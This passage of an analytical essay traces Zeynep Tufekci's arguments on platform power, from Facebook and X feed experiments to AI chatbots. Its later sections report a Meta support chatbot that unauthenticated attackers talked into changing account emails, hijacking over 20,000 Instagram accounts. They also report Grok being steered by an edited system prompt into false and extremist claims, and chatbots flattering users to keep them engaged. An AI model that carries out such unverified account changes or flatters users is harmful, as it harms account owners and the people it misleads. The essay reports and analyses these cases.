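### Later experiments on feeds, advertisements and mood

The largest body of later evidence comes from a collaboration between academics and Meta, Facebook's parent company, around the 2020 presidential election. Participants consented, the academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

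In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced how much 23,377 users saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. For three months, such content made up 36.2% of what the treated users saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. People spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their polarization and political knowledge did not change significantly over three months.

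In a more drastic experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid people to stop using Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (2024) reports little or no effect on political views. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced net votes for Donald Trump, but the estimate did not meet the threshold for statistical significance they had set in advance.

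Many of the same researchers tested political advertising in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, published in March 2026. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed all political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks. For other Facebook users, they removed only those targeted using data the advertiser had supplied, which is close to the targeting that worried Tufekci. Neither change had a detectable effect on knowledge, polarization, turnout or votes. The advertisements may still have been worth buying, because a Cato Institute brief estimates that $1,000 of extra advertising could have gained at most 8.7 new voters, compared with about six for television in earlier research.

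These results suggest that feeds and targeted advertisements don't move political opinion much, but they don't rule out effects as small as those in the voting experiments. Nyhan and colleagues could exclude changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but the largest effects in the contagion study were 0.02. The advertising paper gives its limit on turnout effects as 0.0069 percentage points, which is too precise to be possible with a sample of that size. The intended figure was almost certainly 0.69 points, which is larger than the effect Facebook measured in 2010. No platform was trying to push people towards one side in any of these experiments. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, partly for ethical reasons.

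A study of X, formerly Twitter, did find a change in opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users in the summer of 2023 to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, and 4,965 people completed the experiment. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved an index of opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalty and their hostility towards the other side did not change.

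Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after it was turned off. This may explain some of the null results from Meta, since people who had used a ranked feed for years would already have been influenced by it. But the effect on X appeared in a group of only about 1,200 people, who had previously avoided the default feed and may not resemble other users.

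The best evidence on mood also comes from people who left the platforms. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) compared users who stayed off for six weeks with others who stayed off for one. Those who left Facebook for longer reported an improvement of 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. The gain for Instagram was 0.041, which was not significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. By comparison, an average psychological treatment produces a gain of 0.27. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a study of the 2022 French presidential election, pooled its results with earlier experiments and estimated a gain of 0.05 from leaving Facebook.

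Participants in these experiments reported how they felt, unlike those in the contagion study. If giving up Facebook for weeks changes mood this little, hiding some emotional posts for one week probably changed it very little on average. But a company trying to make people feel worse could affect mood more than its ordinary product does.

### Does tailoring help?

The mechanism Tufekci describes depends on modelling individuals, so it matters whether a message tailored to one person persuades better than a good message sent to everyone. AI chatbots have made this easier to test because they can adapt their arguments during a conversation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and party, it was more persuasive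 in 64.4% of the debates where human and AI performance differed. Without those facts, it did about as well as humans.

A much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found less benefit from personalisation. It tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Extra training for persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%, while personalisation added less than one percentage point of opinion change. The most persuasive models made more factual claims but were less accurate. These results weaken the case for the modelling step in Tufekci's account, but not for the testing step, because persuasion improved when developers trained models on what had worked. The studies also don't cover using a model only to choose who receives a message, as in her election example, where every recipient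 gets the same reminder.

### Would anyone notice, and has it happened?

A selective reminder to vote could be as hard to spot as the contagion experiment was. Facebook showed its 2010 reminder to about 98% of the users in the study, so a platform that wanted to tilt an election could send the usual reminder but withhold it from some users. Few of them would notice, because they wouldn't be expecting it.

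Epstein and colleagues argue that this makes platforms different from ordinary campaigners. Rival parties can answer each other's advertisements, but they can't counter a message they don't know about on a system they don't control, and the message leaves no public record. The researchers also ran experiments with 2,133 American voters on a simulated Twitter feed. News alerts favouring one candidate shifted voting preferences by up to 87%, and only 2.1% of those who saw the alerts recognised the bias. The shift is weak evidence about real elections, because the candidates were Australians whom the participants had barely heard of, and some alerts falsely reported that one had been charged with a crime.

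However, a platform may not be able to keep such a system secret. The employees who built it could talk about it, and outsiders can collect evidence without the platform's help. Gauthier and colleagues did this by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the posts in their feeds. With enough volunteers from both parties, researchers could check who was getting a reminder to vote, but only if they were already recording feeds on election day.

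Facebook assigned its voting messages at random, without regard to party. X comes closest to a real case of political motives, because its algorithm promoted conservative posts, demoted traditional news outlets and changed some users' opinions. Elon Musk had bought the company the year before the experiment, but he did not publicly endorse Trump until a year after it, and an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before he owned the company. The algorithm also kept people more engaged, and measurements of the feed can't show whether anyone at X wanted the political effect or whether it was a by-product of holding people's attention.

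## Which parts of the argument return in her writing on AI?

In her later work, Tufekci cared less about whether a platform meant to influence anyone. She remained concerned with power, but soon stopped citing the company experiments she had used as evidence of it. Consent was central to her 2018 columns on privacy and her 2019 affidavit, yet she rarely raises it when writing about AI. The powerful party also changes over the years, from Facebook to whoever can pay Facebook, and by 2025 it is often the state.

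### Persuasion without a plan

Her 2015 law-journal article *Algorithmic Harms Beyond Facebook and Google* is about what she calls computational agency, meaning software that makes decisions with no objectively right answer, such as whom to hire or which news to show. Nobody can prove that a News Feed is in the wrong order, because there is no correct order. One of her examples was Facebook's voting experiment, and another did not involve an experiment. When protests broke out in Ferguson, Missouri, in August 2014 after a police officer killed Michael Brown, her Twitter feed was full of the news, while Facebook mostly showed her friends' charity ice-bucket videos.

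By 2017 she was calling such systems AI. In *We're building a dystopia just to make people click on ads*, a TED talk, she said people should most fear "how the people in power will use artificial intelligence" and called robots run amok a distant threat. Her term for the danger was "persuasion architecture". Supermarkets put sweets at children's eye level beside the till, but every shopper sees the same display. Online, a company can work out each person's weak spot and target it on a private screen.

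In her TED talk, Tufekci imagined an algorithm that sells tickets to Las Vegas. Trained on past buyers, it might learn that people with bipolar disorder buy more readily when they are about to become manic, without anyone at the company knowing what it had found. When she once gave this example to a group of computer scientists, one told her that he had detected the onset of mania from social media posts and had felt unable to publish the result. She told the audience that withholding it hadn't solved the problem, because companies were already developing the technology. The example returns to the argument of her 2014 subtitle, but whereas Facebook knew things that its users didn't, the company selling tickets doesn't know what its algorithm has learned, so it couldn't warn its customers even if it wanted to.

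She gave the contagion study one sentence, saying that what the algorithm picks "can affect your emotions", a stronger claim than a count of emotional words can support. She also presented the estimates of extra voters from Facebook's two election experiments as established. She said nothing about consent, except that Facebook disclosed the 2010 experiment after the fact. She did return to the contrast between fear and seduction, saying that George Orwell's *1984* was the wrong dystopia for this century because people notice terror and resist it, but might not even know that they were living under quiet manipulation.

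Near the end, Tufekci told her audience that either advertisements on Facebook don't work and the company is a half-trillion-dollar con, or its influence is a serious worry. But advertising can be worth billions while changing very few people's minds, which fits the studies of political advertising in 2020.

### The YouTube claim and its critics

Tufekci came to her best-known claim about algorithms by accident, while checking quotations from Donald Trump's 2016 rallies on YouTube. She noticed that the site had started to recommend and autoplay white supremacist videos. When she opened another account and watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, YouTube led her to conspiracy theories about the 11 September attacks. Videos about vegetarianism led to ones about veganism, and videos about jogging to ones about ultramarathons. She wrote in her March 2018 New York Times column, *YouTube,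 the Great Radicalizer*, that the site "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

She didn't think that YouTube's engineers had planned this. Google, which owns the site, earns more the longer people watch, and she suspected that an algorithm built to hold attention had ended up promoting extreme material because it holds attention best. The column mentions neither consent nor experiments by the company. It attributes the platform's power to a business model that influences people without anyone choosing the result, whereas in Facebook's 2014 study, named researchers had picked which posts to withhold.

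The evidence was thin, and she admitted that good data was hard to get. Apart from her own viewing, she relied mainly on a Wall Street Journal investigation and on Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who had tracked YouTube's recommendations before the 2016 election. According to Chaslot, a viewer was many times more likely to end up with a pro-Trump video than a pro-Clinton one, whichever candidate they started with. The Internet Governance Project cites The Guardian's breakdown of his data, in which 55% of recommendations helped Trump and 16% helped Clinton, but disputes the newspaper's conclusion that the algorithm was distorting the truth.

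A year later, YouTube promised to recommend less "borderline content", a change it said would affect fewer than 1% of videos. Tufekci replied in Scientific American's *YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm Has a Dark Side* that the problem was deep and structural, because the site still gained from whatever people watched most. She suggested turning off recommendations on school laptops, a far more specific remedy than any in her 2014 essay.

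Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, quoted her sentence about radicalising instruments as an example of a sweeping claim for which they believed no compelling evidence existed. Their review in *Nature* covers several studies of YouTube:

- far-left and far-right sources together made up less than 0.5% of watch time from 2016 to 2019
- in the second half of 2020, 6.3% of users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels
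- only 0.4% of the algorithm's recommendations led to videos from such channels
- automated accounts that followed the recommendations saw less partisan material than the real people whose viewing histories they had copied

The watch-time figure is the strongest evidence against her claim, because it covers the years when she was writing. She ended the 2018 column by warning that YouTube was potentially "helping to radicalize billions of people", and half a percent of viewing is incompatible with radicalization on that scale. The 2020 figures are weaker evidence against her, because YouTube had changed its recommendations by then, and Budak and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may have been worse earlier.

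Budak and colleagues argue that people mostly find extreme videos because they are looking for them. In one study, 41% of views of far-right videos came from links on other sites and 36% followed another video on YouTube. They acknowledge that demand is hard to separate from the algorithm's influence, because recommendations depend on what people have already watched. A smaller version of Tufekci's claim may therefore still be true. A site with a billion users could push several thousand of them towards extremism without noticeably changing any average, and Budak and colleagues want platforms to release the data on heavy viewers that would settle the question. A Medium article, excerpted by the Social Science Research Council as *All YouTube, Not Just the Algorithm, is a Far-Right Propaganda Machine*, raised a different objection. It credits Tufekci with first stating the theory, but its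 title blames YouTube as a whole.

### Chatbots and their owners

When ChatGPT appeared, she wrote mostly about schools. In *What Would Plato Say About ChatGPT?*, from December 2022, she found many of its answers cogent, but some on harder subjects were plausible and flatly wrong, and only a reader who already knew the subject could tell. She wanted pupils to use it for research and then write their essays in class. She did not discuss consent, experiments on users or the power of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. She worried instead that schools might respond to cheating with more surveillance software and false accusations. She expected the technology to transform many occupations soon, and she closed by calling for policies to protect people whose skills it supersedes, a passage that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2022) quoted.

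The owner's role is much more visible with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. In May 2025 Grok repeatedly brought up a nonexistent "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot, and then published the prompt, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Tufekci had asked Grok what happened, and it produced what looked like the altered instructions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cautioned that a chatbot can invent such a text, though xAI's explanation broadly matched the one Grok produced.

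In July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler. In *Musk's chatbot started spouting Nazi propaganda. That's not the scariest part* (2025), Tufekci traced this to a new instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. Musk had earlier asked his followers for "divisive facts" to train Grok on. She called language models in general "plausibility engines", which produce whatever output seems most plausible given their training data, and said that companies can nudge them but not control them. Google had the opposite problem in 2024, when its Gemini model, told not to make its pictures too white and male, generated black Nazis and female popes.

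This is nearly the opposite of her 2014 argument that a few owners could steer the public precisely. She doesn't repeat that argument in the July column, but the May episode supports it better than anything in her essay on Facebook. One edit to Grok's prompt changed what it told people all over X. No user saw the edit, and people noticed the change only because the answers were absurd. An instruction to speak a little more kindly of one political party might have lasted for months. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders check for such changes, which Facebook's users could never do, but it reveals nothing about how the company trained the model.

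PolitiFact quotes Musk's explanation that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated" by its users. Tufekci saw a commercial motive in that eagerness. She wrote that companies design chatbots to be liked, and that the bots flatter users to keep them engaged. This is the part of her Grok column closest to the power by seduction that she described in 2014.

### Lost proof and the fear of the state

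In August 2025 the television host Chris Cuomo shared a fake video of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who told him to use his critical thinking skills. In *The AOC deepfake was terrible. The proposed solution is delusional*, Tufekci (2025) replied that those skills would soon be useless against AI video. She argued that photographs and audio had already stopped being proof, and that video was following them. A neighbour caught on camera scratching a car could call the recording a fake, or make a fake one showing somebody else. Pfefferkorn notes in *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact* that the video Cuomo shared carried a prominent label saying it was AI-generated. His mistake is therefore a poor example of the problem, since he could have avoided it by reading the label.

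The column is about the power of governments rather than platforms. Tufekci feared that a government would use its own surveillance cameras and rules of evidence to establish what was authentic, until courts accepted only official recordings. She hoped instead for cryptographic authentication that anybody could use. She also conceded that deepfakes had done less harm in elections than many people feared, because partisans will believe even a crude forgery that suits them. This is close to Budak and colleagues' point about demand, and it fits awkwardly with her 2017 warning about finely targeted political persuasion.

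On 2 December 2025 she gave a keynote to nearly 10,000 people at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. The abstract, NeurIPS's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, focuses on "Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence" rather than superintelligent saviours or killer machines. Societies use difficulty as proof. A careful cover letter, for example, shows that an applicant really wants the job. Cheap AI removes the difficulty long before it matches human ability. The abstract doesn't mention consent or experiments. One attendee's notes, Yin's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, list among the usual mistakes about new technology the assumption that those who hold power now will control it. Her own warnings about Facebook had rested on something like that assumption.

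That week she also addressed a radiology conference in Chicago, where she said that her nightmare was "less Terminator and more Big Brother", as Klenske (2025) reported in *Why Everyone is Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI*. In 2017 she had told her TED audience that Orwell's was the wrong dystopia, and she expected companies to quietly watch people so they could sell to them. By 2025 she instead expected people to accept open surveillance because nothing else would count as proof.

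Tufekci's 2014 argument returns most fully in an unsigned summary by Princeton's AI and Society Lab, whose home page carries the title of her keynote. The lab predicts that AI companies will copy social media's business model and earn money from advertisements and sponsored answers. A few corporations would then own "a speaking machine" that gives advice, flattery and companionship to billions, and could offer its persuasive power to the highest bidder or the strongest government. The lab calls this more urgent than "far-fetched future scenarios", but grants that many of the risks in those scenarios deserve attention, as it must, because a harm that arrives sooner isn't evidence that a later one won't come.

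### The column of June 2026

Tufekci wrote about what AI can't do in "The Unstoppable Force of A.I. Hype Is Meeting One Immovable Fact", published in The New York Times on 30 June 2026. The long extracts in Simanaitis's *Dr. Zeynep Tufekci Clarifies A.I* mention neither consent nor experiments. She argues that language models can only assess which answers are probable, and that this would be true even if companies trained them only on peer-reviewed science. Companies can nudge the models but never be sure that this will work. AI therefore does best where an automatic check can show whether the output is right, as in computer programming. She says most jobs aren't like that, including surgery, customer service and teaching nine-year-olds.

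Her main example was a support chatbot at Meta. According to 9to5Mac, attackers who weren't logged in asked it to add a new email address to someone else's Instagram account, and it did. It then sent a code to the new address, which the attackers used to change the password and lock the owner out. Meta put the number of compromised accounts at about 20,225, which matches her "more than 20,000", while Isaac and Tan (2026) give a higher figure in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*. One of the accounts belonged to Barack Obama's White House.

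Tufekci saw this as the technology "working the way it was designed", but the design of Meta's tool seems at least as much to blame. Scammers fool human help desks too, which usually guard against them with a fixed rule that nobody can change an address without proving who they are. A chatbot that couldn't break that rule could have been fooled just as easily without doing any damage. Her other two examples are old. The Air Canada customer who won a refund after a chatbot gave him wrong information had used it in November 2022, before ChatGPT was available, and McDonald's ended its trial of automated drive-through ordering in 2024.

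One result since June supports her exception for checkable work. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and described the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). But the result is hard to reconcile with her explanation for the exception. A checker can only confirm a proof, and the models had found this one the day before the Lean version existed. Perhaps the models do only produce probable text, but if so, they can work out much more that way than she implies.

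Customer service is a harder test. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that call centre jobs worldwide had fallen 5.3% from their peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, though that doesn't prove the chatbots caused it. In the Philippines, contact centres and related firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to industry association figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). That count includes other outsourced office work and ends with 2025, so both reports can be right. Nearly 95% of the jobs at the peak remain, roughly as she would expect, but the industry is now shrinking after more than ten years of growth.

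Tufekci had already proposed a better test in Chicago where, according to Klenske's report, she said the question is whether a machine is "good enough to use at scale", not whether it is better than a human. A company may replace its call-centre staff with a worse service if the savings outweigh the complaints. Her June examples show that chatbots do the job badly, but not whether employers will use them.

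### Too persuasive or too unreliable?

Tufekci's fear that machines will persuade too well is mostly consistent with her criticism that they are unreliable, because persuasion doesn't require accuracy. The most persuasive chatbots in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were also less accurate, and "plausibility engine" aptly describes a good propagandist. Persuasion can also succeed with a much higher failure rate than customer support can. A platform that wins over only one extra voter in 300 may still decide a close election, while a support bot that hands over one account in 300 is a disaster. In her TED talk, Tufekci had already said that algorithmic guesses about people would often be wrong and that the powerful would use them anyway.

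The two arguments differ on control. If companies can't direct their models, it is less clear that owning one gives them power over the public. Yet in 2014 Tufekci regarded nudging people as a very effective form of power, although nobody can be sure how a particular person will respond to a nudge. Likewise, an owner who can't predict each of a chatbot's answers can still test two versions on a large number of users and keep the one that moves more of them in the desired direction. This is A/B testing, which is central to her essay on Facebook but which she doesn't mention in her columns on chatbots.
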